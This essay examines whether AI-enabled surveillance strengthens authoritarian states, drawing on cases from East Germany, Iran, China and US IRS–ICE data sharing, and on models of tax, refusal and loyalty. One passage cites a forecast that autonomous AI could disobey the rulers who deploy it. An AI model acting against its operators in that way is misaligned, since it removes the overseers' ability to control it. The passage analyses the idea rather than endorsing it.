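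The Stasi knew who the organised opposition was. In June 1989 it reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members, few enough for the police to have arrested them all in a night. It considered about 60 of these members the hard core.

But most of the people who brought down the East German state were not on the list. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through Hungary. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the security forces did not shoot. Nine days later, Erich Honecker's colleagues removed him as leader, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened.

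Opponents of the East German state were far weaker in its early years, but so was the Stasi, and in June 1953 Soviet tanks crushed an uprising that had spread across the country. In 1989 the Soviet Union kept its troops in their barracks, so the East German leadership would have had to use its own forces against a much larger movement, with no promise of Soviet help. The leadership lost outside backing first, and then the will to use force. We can't fully separate the two, because leaders who expected Soviet help might have given different orders in Leipzig.

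More knowledge would probably have made little difference to Honecker, but it might have helped Nicolae Ceaușescu, the ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he called a mass meeting to show how popular he was, and Egorov and Sonin note that a recording shows his surprise at the crowd's anger. He apparently also overestimated his support in the army and the security services. A ruler in his position would benefit from better information about the public, but he needs better information about his officers even more.

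### Governments that fell and governments that lasted

More recent cases also suggest that the loyalty of armed men matters more than the amount of surveillance. The table gives each regime's approximate rank for average digital repression between 2000 and 2017 among the 89 regimes that Frantz and colleagues scored, where 1 is the most repressive. The accounts of Tunisia, Egypt and Syria come from The Business Standard's *Authoritarian regimes collapse suddenly, but Iran is being held together*.

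| Regime | Rank for digital repression | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, fell in 2011 | 3 | The army protected protesters from the regime's internal security forces |
| Egypt, fell in 2011 | 20 | Army leaders gave up President Hosni Mubarak to save themselves |
| Syria, fell in 2024 | 19 | Rebels attacked, and neither Iran nor Russia intervened |
| Bangladesh, fell in 2024 | 14 | After weeks of student-led protests, the army would no longer hold back the crowds |
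| Iran, survived 2026 | 12 | Security forces shot protesters and stayed loyal during a war |
| China, still in power | 8 | The leadership has faced no lost war or open split in the army |

Because these six regimes were chosen for contrast, they cannot be used to estimate how often surveillance saves a government, and the ranks are out of date for the later cases. But the regimes that fell had plenty of digital control. Research cited by Frantz and colleagues found that the Syrian government had used internet surveillance to choose its targets more precisely. This did not help it when a rebel army approached Damascus.

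Iran's government had a much harder year than China's. The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) describes a system that links people's identities to their phones and online activity, and takes live footage even from privately owned cameras. When protests over the economy began in December 2025, some people received text messages saying the authorities had noted their presence at "illegal gatherings". The messages were meant to deter protest, but they failed. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), the protests reached all 31 provinces and millions of people took part.

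On 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and over the next days security forces fired into crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. Officials announced 3,117 deaths, while a human rights organisation that the UN mission considered credible estimated more than 7,000. Surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards, when they used face recognition and phone data to find people they thought had attended, some of whom had not. One estimate put arrests at more than 50,000 by mid-February. The government therefore ended the protests by killing people, then used its records to make another wave harder to organise.

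On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's own surveillance system had helped them find him. Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to follow the bodyguards of senior officials, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Israeli officials said they had also broken into security service databases and used AI to search the data for clues to leaders' movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Iran had routed communications through central hubs to let it cut off its citizens, so messages from officials, guards and their relatives passed through the same hubs.

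Legibility can therefore serve whoever gains access to the records, as it did when German occupiers took over the Dutch population registers. AI adds to the danger because cameras increasingly analyze footage themselves. Some send a digital description of each face along with the video, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, so an intruder can receive identifications as well as pictures.

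Even so, the regime survived, although Israel's military counted more than 250 senior officials killed by the end of March. Asadzade (2026), in *Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, gives three reasons why no uprising followed. Power in Iran is spread across the Revolutionary Guards, the clergy, the courts and other bodies, so the system did not depend on one man. Civilians under bombardment cared more about safety than about changing the government, and talk of redrawing Iran's borders angered even some of the government's critics. Asadzade also found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership.

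The regime was still in place at the end of November, although the attacks had weakened it militarily. Journal21's *Das iranische Regime hat überlebt, doch wie viel Rückhalt hat es?* (2026) reports that some observers credit a rally-around-the-flag effect, in which even opponents unite behind a government under attack. That effect is hard to measure in a country that had just arrested tens of thousands of protesters. It is also hard to know how the regime would have fared without the war, which gave it enemies abroad and, according to rights groups quoted in Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026), an excuse for harsher repression at home. The exiled opposition was also quarrelling, which surveillance of Iranians at home cannot explain.

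China's survival is weaker evidence because nothing comparable has tested its leaders recently. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, call the evidence on Chinese surveillance ambiguous. The China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded rising public dissent even as digital control has spread. Some of that rise could come from better counting, and dissent might have been higher still without the surveillance. Like Pei, Carrozza and colleagues stress the Communist Party's network of neighbourhood committees and local officials, which the party built up long before AI. The party guards against its own army with an even older method, appointing loyal officers. Egorov and Sonin cite an analysis of 12,000 military appointments, which found that leaders favour political loyalty over combat experience when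 they worry more about threats at home than abroad.

### The risk from the security services

If loyalty decides whether regimes last, the most important effect of AI may be on the people who work for the ruler. The Stasi needed a vast number of employees and informers. Frantz and colleagues argue that a dictator can now buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it. A smaller service has fewer people who might refuse an order, and the ruler can use the same cameras that watch dissidents to see which colonels meet privately.

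*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police and soldiers hold a government back. They can refuse orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it harms the communities they come from. If AI takes over much of their work, both limits become weaker. Needing fewer officers also lowers the revolt floor. The ruler can leave the rest of the population with less, because fewer of the people who suffer have a relative in the police.

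A smaller service may also be more dangerous to the ruler. Egorov and Sonin describe a ruler who relies on a security chief to judge how serious a plot is. Some plots are hopeless, and the rest succeed only if the chief joins them. If he joins a hopeless plot, the ruler punishes him, but if the plot succeeds, there is no ruler left to do so. The chief always recognises a serious plot, but sometimes mistakes a hopeless one for a serious one. When a plot looks serious, he joins it if the plotters offer him a bribe b such that

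b > c(1 − λ) · θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of plots that are hopeless, λ is the share of hopeless plots that he recognises as hopeless, and c is what he loses if he joins a plot that fails.

Suppose half of all plots against a ruler are hopeless, and a security chief loses 100 if he joins a plot that fails. If he can recognise half of the hopeless plots, he will join any other plot for a bribe above 50, paid only if it succeeds. If better surveillance lets him recognise 90% of them, he will do it for anything above 10, because he can be fairly sure of joining the winning side. Egorov and Sonin use this model to explain why insecure dictators surround themselves with loyal but incompetent people. An AI system that makes the security service more competent would give these dictators the same reason to fear betrayal.

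The model leaves out surveillance of the chief himself. Suppose the ruler can monitor him separately and so defeats half of the serious plots he joins. Even the more capable chief would then want a bribe above 120, because a plot that looks serious to him would now be more likely to fail than succeed. So the same technology can make a security chief much easier to bribe if he controls the system, or much harder if the ruler can use it to watch him.

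The head of a surveillance agency may gain a form of informational bargaining power. A ruler who no longer has to ask villages about their harvests, or wait for neighbours to inform on one another, may have to ask the agency's head for its findings. Egorov and Sonin observe that relying on secret services for information amounts to sharing power and its rewards with them. Some of the leverage that citizens lose may therefore go to the officials who run the surveillance systems, without benefiting citizens.

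Rulers have long set officials to watch one another. The Iran scholar Saeid Golkar describes how Khamenei placed clerics at every level of the armed forces, down to platoons, to teach loyalty and report dissent. Khamenei also rewarded officers financially and punished them selectively. No commander had defected after the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, according to the Middle East Forum's *Survival over Defection*. These methods kept commanders from changing sides openly, but they did not expose everyone inside the regime whom Israel had recruited as a spy.

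A ruler who buys surveillance technology also depends on whoever made it. Contracts obtained by Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, show that Iran secretly bought the Russian face recognition program FindFace in 2019. Chinese companies had been supporting Iran's surveillance and censorship since at least 2010. A supplier could stop maintaining a system or let another government into it. A ruler with imported software may depend on a foreign company to help find opponents, much as East Germany's leaders depended on Soviet troops. So far, though, this danger is mainly a reason for caution, since no regime in the table fell because a supplier withdrew.

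*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A secret police force can threaten a dissident or a disloyal engineer, but it can't frighten software into confessing or obeying. AI that replaces workers could also leave a regime with more unemployed and angry citizens. These are forecasts, and the risk of disobedient AI matters only if rulers give AI systems enough independence to act against them. In Iran, an enemy used the leaders' machines, which is an older problem than AI acting on its own.

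Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to matter most in countries becoming more autocratic. A government without a network of local officials like China's can now buy a ready-made surveillance system, which could help it gain control it would otherwise have struggled to win. But it may also lack the established party, carefully chosen officers and rival security bodies that kept the Chinese and Iranian leaderships together. It will also have to trust the few people who know how to run the system.

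## Hiding and open refusal

A farmer who doesn't want to give up a tenth of his harvest can hide some of the grain or openly refuse to pay. Hiding works only while officials don't know about it. If he refuses openly, officials know who he is and what he owes, and must decide whether to punish him. Open refusal works when punishing him would do the state more harm than good.

Better information lets a state find what people hide, but it helps much less against open refusal. People who can no longer hide things may still not refuse openly. A farmer can bury grain on his own, but if he alone defies the tax collector, he will probably lose his farm. He will therefore probably pay unless his neighbours refuse with him.

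### Evasion without confrontation

Scott spent much of his career studying people who disobeyed quietly. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a rice-growing village in Malaysia, where poor villagers rarely confronted landlords or officials. Instead, they worked slowly, pretended not to understand instructions and stole small amounts of rice. Farmers owed the state an Islamic tithe on their harvest. They evaded it without riots or petitions, by declaring less land than they farmed and handing over less grain than they had declared, some of it wet or dirty. As a result, the state received only a small part of what they owed.

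Scott called this everyday resistance. It needs no leaders or meetings, so police have no organisers to arrest. But it doesn't give people a say in government. The Malaysian farmers paid less of the tithe, but it stayed in force.

People can also hide by moving away. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argued that many of the hill peoples of mainland Southeast Asia descended from people who had fled the taxes, forced labour and conscription of lowland kingdoms. They often grew roots such as cassava, which a family can leave in the ground until they need it. A tax collector can see from a distance when a rice field is ripe and knows when to arrive, but he would have to dig up cassava himself. Some historians doubt that so many hill people were fugitives, and Scott thought his account no longer applied after about 1950, when modern states could reach the hills.

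Alston and Carugati cite evidence from Mesopotamia that people moved to remote areas to avoid taxes, forced labour and conscription. Writing appeared there around 3300 BCE, and the evidence dates from almost a thousand years later.

### When a tax return gives away an address

Some people come out of hiding because the state promises not to use what it learns against them. Immigrants in the United States who cannot get a Social Security number can file tax returns with a number called an ITIN. Many ITIN holders have no legal right to live in the country. Earlier administrations assured them that filing would not put them at risk of deportation, according to Axios' *Mass. tax preparers brace for "chilling effect" among immigrants* (2026). The tax office learned what they earned and in return kept their addresses from immigration officers.

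In April 2025, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share data with the Department of Homeland Security. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in July the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. By law, ICE first had to supply an address for each person. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. It gave ICE 47,289 records, fewer than 4% of those ICE had asked for.

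This was simple record matching, which needs no AI. It was fast because nobody reviewed individual cases. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

The courts have so far sided with the taxpayers. Two federal judges had blocked the agreement by February 2026, when the IRS admitted in court that it had shared data on thousands of people by mistake (Bloomberg Government, *IRS Mistakenly Shares Data on Thousands of Immigrants With ICE*, 2026). On 8 September 2026, an appeals court upheld one of these orders, a preliminary injunction. The court found only that the arrangement "likely" broke the law (Law360, *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*), so the case may continue. ICE can still ask for information about individuals in specific circumstances, according to the Asian Law Caucus, which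 brought one of the lawsuits. As with earlier limits on American surveillance, the correction came after officials already had the records.

Some people inside the tax office also objected. Several of its leaders resigned, including the acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The New ICE-IRS Data Sharing Agreement Has Three Problems*. The administration has since proposed asking people directly for their citizenship status on the main income tax return, according to Associated Press' *A new Trump proposal would require tax filers to disclose citizenship status* (2026). Immigration officers want this information.

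Tax preparers say many immigrants stopped filing, but their figures vary widely. One in California's Central Valley lost about a third of her clients in the 2026 season (23ABC's *Tax Season 2026* (2026)). The Latin Times reports falls of more than half at a Milwaukee firm and only 7% at a California one. A preparer who loses a client may not know whether that person stopped filing, switched preparers or left the country, so we cannot infer from these reports how many people are now hiding.

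Fear alone can reduce tax filing. New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) reported that tax preparers in the San Francisco Bay Area saw about 20% fewer people filing with ITINs in 2017, when the IRS was not yet sharing addresses on this scale.

### What the government loses when immigrants stop filing

The Yale Budget Lab forecast in April 2025 that the agreement would reduce federal revenue by $25 billion in the 2026 fiscal year and by about $313 billion over ten years, with a ten-year range of $147 billion to $479 billion (CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Could Lose Billions in Revenue Due to Fewer Unauthorized Immigrants*). The forecast came before any court blocked the agreement, and the researchers warned that it depended heavily on what immigrants and their employers did.

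The government doesn't necessarily lose money when immigrants stop filing, because many have tax taken from their wages whether they file or not. Suppose a worker earns $30,000. She and her employer together pay $4,590 in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare. Her employer also withholds $2,000 in income tax, although she owes only $1,500. If she files, she gets $500 back. If she stops filing but keeps her job, the government keeps the $500. It loses money only if she moves to an employer who pays cash and reports nothing. It then loses $6,090, which is the $4,590 in payroll taxes plus the $1,500 she owed in income tax.

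Most of the forecast loss must therefore come from people leaving the formal economy. Immigrants working without authorisation paid about $66 billion in federal taxes in 2023, about two-thirds of it payroll tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS to Lose Billions in Revenue If Migrants Stop Filing Taxes* (2025). Their other federal taxes came to about $22 billion, less than the $25 billion the Budget Lab expected the government to lose in 2026.

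The forecast will be hard to check, because a fall in revenue could easily come from fewer audits and the IRS has delayed its next estimate of unpaid tax. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, including a third of its revenue agents and tax examiners. Revenue from enforcement fell by nearly $5 billion that year. The Budget Lab expects the staff cuts to cost $600 billion over ten years, almost twice its forecast for the data sharing.

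Immigrants did have some informational bargaining power, because the government got them to file tax returns by promising confidentiality. But the revenue lost if they stopped filing would be only about 0.1% of US GDP, and a government that puts deportations first may accept that loss. A worker who stops filing also gives up any refund, and ICE may still find her through the utility records it buys.

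### Tools for hiding

People can also use technology to hide. Alston and Carugati examine three kinds, each of which conceals something different.

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and the company that carries it holds scrambled text. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp create a new key for each message, so somebody who steals one key can read only a small part of the conversation. Police who want the rest have to get hold of a phone or persuade a participant to cooperate.

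A virtual private network, or VPN, hides which websites a person visits. It sends their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a company's server, so the local internet provider sees only the tunnel. The VPN company can see both ends, so users have to trust it instead.

Most cryptocurrencies publish every transaction permanently, but shielded payment networks hide who paid whom. Tornado Cash, a "mixing" service, pools many people's deposits. Each person can then withdraw money to a new address by proving that they made a deposit, without revealing which one.

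Governments have been least tolerant of hidden payments. In August 2022, the United States Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, its first sanctions on open-source software. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A jury still convicted one of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm, on one count that August. A Dutch court had already sentenced another founder to more than five years in prison, and he has appealed.

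VPNs are legal in the United States, but China licenses providers and Russia has blocked many of them. Some American legislators have considered restrictions because people use VPNs to get around state laws that require websites to check visitors' ages.

Governments have legitimate reasons for some of this, since thieves and violent groups also use hidden payments. Alston and Carugati take no position on whether each response was right, but they note that American prosecutors have concentrated on the people who build these tools. This makes sense for a state with limited staff, because a tool with millions of users may have only a few developers.

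Hiding also works better when more people do it. If 50 people in a city of 100,000 use a VPN, police can investigate all of them, but a list of 40,000 users is nearly useless. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. These tactics work in a crowd but make a person walking alone more conspicuous.

Encryption doesn't keep a group's messages from the police if an officer has joined the group or a member shows them the messages. In 2026, police in Delhi followed hundreds of groups on services that included WhatsApp, which encrypts its messages.

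### Safety in numbers

A government that has identified everyone who disobeys still has to punish them. Suppose cameras have identified all 2 million people who openly broke a rule. If police and courts can impose 5,000 penalties a day, they will need 400 days to penalise each person once. Faster software will not shorten this, because the delay comes from officers and judges.

The risk to each person therefore depends on how many others refuse. The table assumes that each penalty is a fine of 100 and that police choose people at random.

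| People refusing | Chance of a fine on a given day | Average cost of refusing per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.25 |

If people are willing to pay up to 5 a day to break the rule, refusing is worth the risk only when more than 100,000 people do it. Below that number, people drop out, which raises the risk for the rest until hardly anyone refuses. Above it, more people join and the risk to each person falls further. The government can easily end refusal at the start, but once 2 million people are refusing, it would need a fine of 2,000 to make refusal as costly for each person as it was when 100,000 people refused.

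This is why people's beliefs about one another matter. In Xu's experiment, digital surveillance discouraged Chinese students from complaining mainly because they expected fewer others to join in. A government can exploit this by making refusers believe they are alone. Police can also avoid the 400-day queue by targeting the organisers. If there are 5,000 of them, officers can reach them all on the first day. But this works badly when refusing only means dressing a certain way in public, because people can do that without organisers.

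### Headscarves in Iran

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair since the early 1980s. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Nationwide protests followed, and many women stopped wearing headscarves. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how the government responded by using AI-driven street cameras to detect these women.

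The police soon had far more violations than they could prosecute. In June 2023, a police spokesman said that in the two months since mid-April, officers had sent nearly a million text messages warning women whom cameras had recorded in cars without a headscarf. They had also temporarily banned about 133,000 cars from the road, confiscated 2,000 and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. This averages about 16,000 warnings and fewer than 70 court referrals a day.

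Cars helped the police because every car has a registered owner, who can lose the car without a trial. Officials also closed cafés and shops that served women without headscarves. A city has far fewer café owners than women, and a café owner who loses a month's income has a strong reason to enforce the rule himself. A state that cannot punish everyone who refuses can punish the smaller number of people they depend on.

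Parliament then passed a much harsher law, with large fines and up to 15 years in prison for repeat offenders. Iran's Supreme National Security Council put it on hold in December 2024, just as it was due to take effect. President Masoud Pezeshkian had called the law ambiguous. The older requirement stayed in force, and officials continued to close businesses and seize cars during 2025. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that even before the uprising of January 2026, the cameras were not stopping women from refusing.

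We can't be sure that the council stopped the law because of mass refusal. Iran's leaders had other reasons to avoid unrest, since the economy was in trouble and their ally, the Syrian government, fell that month. But the new penalties would have affected an enormous number of women, and leaders who feared unrest would have worried about how those women and their families might react.

The women won less enforcement but not a right, so officials can bring the law back or enforce the old one more strictly. The government's response also depends on what people refuse. It tolerated many uncovered heads, but it killed thousands of people when crowds challenged its rule in the protests of January 2026.

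### The end of zero-COVID in China

Until late 2022, China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine. In November, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that pandemic barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Protests spread to several cities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which combined open refusal with a little hiding, because everyone knew what the paper meant but it had no words for the police to punish.

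On 7 December, less than two weeks after the largest protests, the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The economy and the virus were also putting pressure on the government, so the timing alone doesn't show that the protests caused the easing.

The economy grew by 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%, and lockdowns were a major reason for the shortfall. The government was also losing control of the virus. It had already loosened some rules on 11 November, about two weeks before the protests spread, and reported infections reached a record of about 40,000 a day later that month. Contact tracing, like policing, gets harder as the number of people involved grows. If each infected person had 20 close contacts, officials would have had to find 800,000 people a day. With five days of quarantine for each, 4 million would have been in quarantine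 at any time.

The protests probably brought forward the end of zero-COVID, though the policy would probably have ended within months anyway. China reopened in winter, when hospitals are busiest, and before many older people had had a booster dose. A government free to choose the date would have had good reason to wait until spring. But leaders who had lost control of the virus might have moved just as quickly, so the haste does not prove that the protesters caused it.

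The government did not accept that people had a right to refuse. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the authorities detained or pressured some protesters after dropping the rules they had protested against, and suppressed public discussion of the protests. The police could still use footage to identify protesters and deal with them one at a time after the crowds had gone home.

### When the penalty is automatic

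The 400-day queue exists because a person has to impose each penalty. If software sends a fine to everyone the cameras identify, and banks take the money from their accounts, the government can fine all 2 million people on the same day. In the earlier example, refusing would then cost each of them 100 a day however many others refused, so people who would pay at most 5 a day to break the rule would comply.

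Automatic fines would need automatic collection to work. Tax offices in Liberia and Senegal sent out bills that most property owners ignored, and people could ignore fines in the same way. If a bank deducts the fine, the state doesn't need the person to cooperate, much as third-party reporting makes it less reliant on what taxpayers declare. Fines would be much harder to collect from people who live on cash.

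Appeals might also bring the delays back. Suppose the 2 million refusers are among 30 million women, and the software wrongly fines one in a thousand of the other 28 million each day, or 28,000 women. If they all appeal and officials can hear 5,000 cases a day, the backlog grows by 23,000 a day. A government could avoid this by ignoring appeals, as China largely did with its health codes, but the mistaken fines would then give women less reason to obey.

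Freezing a bank account or denying a service is a harsher penalty, but it also harms other people. If 2 million adults cannot use their accounts, landlords go without rent, shops lose customers, and the government loses some of the tax on what those people would have earned and spent. The penalty has to end when people comply, because someone who has lost her account for good has less to lose by continuing to refuse.

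The red health codes in Henan are the clearest example of a penalty that needed almost no staff, because officials could stop people from travelling without sending police to them. An official investigation found that 1,317 bank depositors had received the codes. But the codes only delayed the protest. In July 2022, about a thousand depositors gathered in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Men in plain clothes attacked them, and the next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying the smaller depositors. Superiors had also punished the local officials responsible for the codes, which suggests that Beijing saw a disadvantage in using the system so openly.

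No government has yet shown that automatic penalties can end refusal by millions of people. In principle, though, they could remove the protection people get from refusing openly in large numbers. Those who refuse could still rely on the harm the penalties do to the state itself, and on the chance that people who are not refusing will object.

### When people object to surveillance

Whether other people object may depend on the kind of surveillance and what they know about it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, tested this in two online survey experiments in China in March and April 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 people. Everyone read that digital surveillance helps to catch criminals and control disease. Some also read that the state uses it to collect data on citizens' daily lives, others that the state uses it to suppress dissent, and others both. The passage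 on suppressing dissent mentioned health codes that kept people from withdrawing their savings.

People then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The table shows the approximate average rating and how much lower it was among people who had read about both uses than among those who had read about neither.

| Kind of surveillance | Average support | Change after reading about both uses |
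|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.12 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.14 |
| Tracking a phone's location | 2.7 | −0.27 |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases | 2.2 | −0.22 |

Learning about repression made people less supportive, but the type of surveillance mattered far more. Support was more than a point lower for the analysis of phone use than for public cameras, a difference several times larger than the effect of anything people read. Phone-use analysis was the only type people opposed on average, and people who knew about both uses of street cameras still supported them. Chen and Zhan call the point where risks outweigh benefits the "resistance threshold".

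The surveys don't fully support the name, because Chen and Zhan measured opinions rather than behavior. Someone who opposes phone monitoring in an anonymous survey may still carry a phone everywhere. The respondents were also mostly young internet users, surveyed only months after the end of zero-COVID, when many would have remembered how the state had tracked their phones.

Even so, the results point to a problem for governments that want to know what people might do. Phone data is much more useful for this than street cameras, but collecting it is the kind of surveillance people dislike most. Chen and Zhan expect governments to respond by being more secretive. Secrecy would make people less angry, but surveillance would lose its deterrent effect.

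*Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, another study by the same researchers, tracked behaviour over time. It combined fieldwork with national social surveys that coincided with two pilot surveillance projects. New surveillance made people significantly more likely to follow everyday rules, partly because they watched themselves and one another more closely. The effect faded as people got used to being watched, and strengthening the surveillance did not restore it.

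Chen and Zhan think that people also revise their view of how risky it is to break a rule. We would expect this when a state sees much more than it punishes. A man who crosses on red under a camera every morning for a year and never gets a fine learns that the camera is mostly harmless. If a fine reached his phone each time, he would learn the opposite, and compliance might not fade at all.

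## What a well-informed state still needs from its people

A state that knew every harvest, salary and friendship in the country would still depend on people for things that officials cannot simply take. A daily fine sent to a man's phone may stop him from crossing on red, for example, but it will not make him good at his job.

Slantchev and Kravitz treat wealth as fixed, but a harvest depends on work. Each spring, a farmer decides whether to work hard, and he will do so only if it leaves him with at least 40 more sacks of grain. He harvests 100 sacks if he works hard and 20 if he does the minimum. An official can count every sack, so the state can seize all 100 this autumn. But the farmer will then expect to lose the next harvest too and will do the minimum, leaving only 20 sacks a year to take. If the state instead takes half each year, he keeps 50 sacks by working hard and 10 by doing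 the minimum. The extra 40 are just enough to make the work worthwhile, so the state collects 50 sacks every year. Seizing everything brings in more over two years (120 sacks against 100) but less over three (140 against 150).

The farmer keeps half his grain even though the state knows how much he grew, because it doesn't know how hard he worked. After a harvest of 20 sacks, the official cannot tell laziness from drought. If sensors recorded every hour the farmer spent in the field, the state could order him to work and punish him when he didn't. It would then have to leave him only enough to stop him from running away or revolting. AI could therefore weaken this protection too. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites a warning by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson that AI allows closer monitoring of workers, which would lower their wages.

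Monitoring works best when anyone can recognise good work. A supervisor can see whether a man is digging, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer staring at a faulty design is thinking hard or daydreaming.

### Skill, investment and loyalty

A state cannot seize a skill that people have not learned. Training as a doctor takes years, and a student who expects the state to take most of a doctor's income may choose something easier. A baker who expects the same of her profits may decide not to buy a second oven. The state then has no extra bread to tax, even if it knows exactly how much money she has.

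Skilled people can also leave. Von Knebel notes that Chinese companies have recruited chip engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments surely knew who those engineers were. He also cites the political scientist Carles Boix's argument that owners of movable wealth have less to fear from democracy, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive their money abroad. Oil owners may resist extending the vote partly because they cannot move their wells.

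A state also needs people to carry out its orders. Even if a government can name everyone in a crowd, its soldiers may refuse to shoot. Officials also slow down bad policies by complaining or by struggling to carry them out. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) discusses an automated Australian scheme that demanded debts from welfare recipients, who had to prove that the demands were wrong. It argues that the software shielded ministers from the effects of their policy, and that a scheme run by staff would have collapsed much earlier because of complaints. We cannot check what human staff would have done, and governments have run cruel schemes with many staff, but software does not tire of sending letters as people might.

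### If machines did the work

All of these needs depend on people doing the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between the influence people exert deliberately, such as by voting, and the influence they have because governments and companies cannot function without them. It argues that we tend to underestimate the second kind because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The essay considers three things citizens contribute to the state. The first is tax. If AI produces most of a country's output, the government has less reason to educate people or help them prosper. The second is security, where machines could replace police and soldiers who might refuse orders. The third is law. Judges and officials currently use some discretion in applying it, which disappears if AI drafts statutes and decides cases. The law may also become too complicated for people to use without a machine's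 help.

In a more extreme outcome, which Carvalho calls a tail risk, AI and robots would replace other people's labour, so the rich would have no material interest in anyone else's health, schooling or income. Carvalho argues that owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour. A feudal lord, for example, was far more powerful than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate.

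Some of the wealth might even become harder for the state to see. In one of Carvalho's examples, a family stops making cars for sale and uses its factory to build robots that grow its food and clean its house. The family used to pay tax on its profits, its workers' wages and its shopping. Now it buys and sells nothing, so there are no transactions to tax.

Carvalho also expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would have to strike a deal with AI companies to tax profits more heavily, and those companies would gain a say in how it spent the money. This resembles the bargain between medieval rulers and rich taxpayers, except that most citizens would no longer be part of it.

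Von Knebel's review of research on democracy helps explain why he thinks automated labour and rising inequality threaten it more than cheaper repression does. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites shared power, partly because well-armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. He gives more weight to the need for soldiers and educated workers, and to economic growth that narrowed the gap between rich and poor. If automation widens that gap, the poor have more reason to vote for redistribution, so the rich have more to lose from democracy.

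Von Knebel's ranking is a judgement based on other people's research, and he doesn't measure how much each factor contributes. He also names an advantage of democracies that depends directly on information. Soviet planners could not process enough information to run an economy well, and he thinks AI is more likely to remove this weakness of autocracies than any other.

### How far the tax base has to shift

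A state still needs its workers when machines take over some of their tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how automation would affect public finances in the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12%. Wages rise, but workers' share of total income falls. If public services keep up with demand, the budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of GDP.

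Simplified figures show why. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 40% and capital income at 20%, and ignore its other taxes.

| Labour's share of income | Tax from labour | Tax from capital | Total | Share paid by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| 55% | 22 | 9 | 31 | 71% |
| 20% | 8 | 16 | 24 | 33% |

*All tax figures are per 100 of national income.*

When labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, the government loses revenue equal to 1% of national income, but it still gets most of its revenue from workers. It would have to lose far more of that revenue before it could ignore them, and by then it would be short of money unless it had raised taxes on capital. Bastani and colleagues find that even in their main scenario, the deficit would shrink if governments stopped expanding public services as the economy grew. Voters would presumably object, so in its early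 stages automation could make governments seek more consent from citizens to raise taxes or limit services.

### Does AI money work like oil money?

*Gradual Disempowerment* compares a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, reward supporters and pay the police without asking the public for much. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version "the intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in natural resources tend to become less free and less prosperous.

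If oil has this effect, oil-rich countries should be less democratic than they would have been without it. Haber and Menaldo (2008) tested this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* by following individual countries over time, which matters because something else in a country's history could make it both autocratic and dependent on oil. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and less democracy. The version published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

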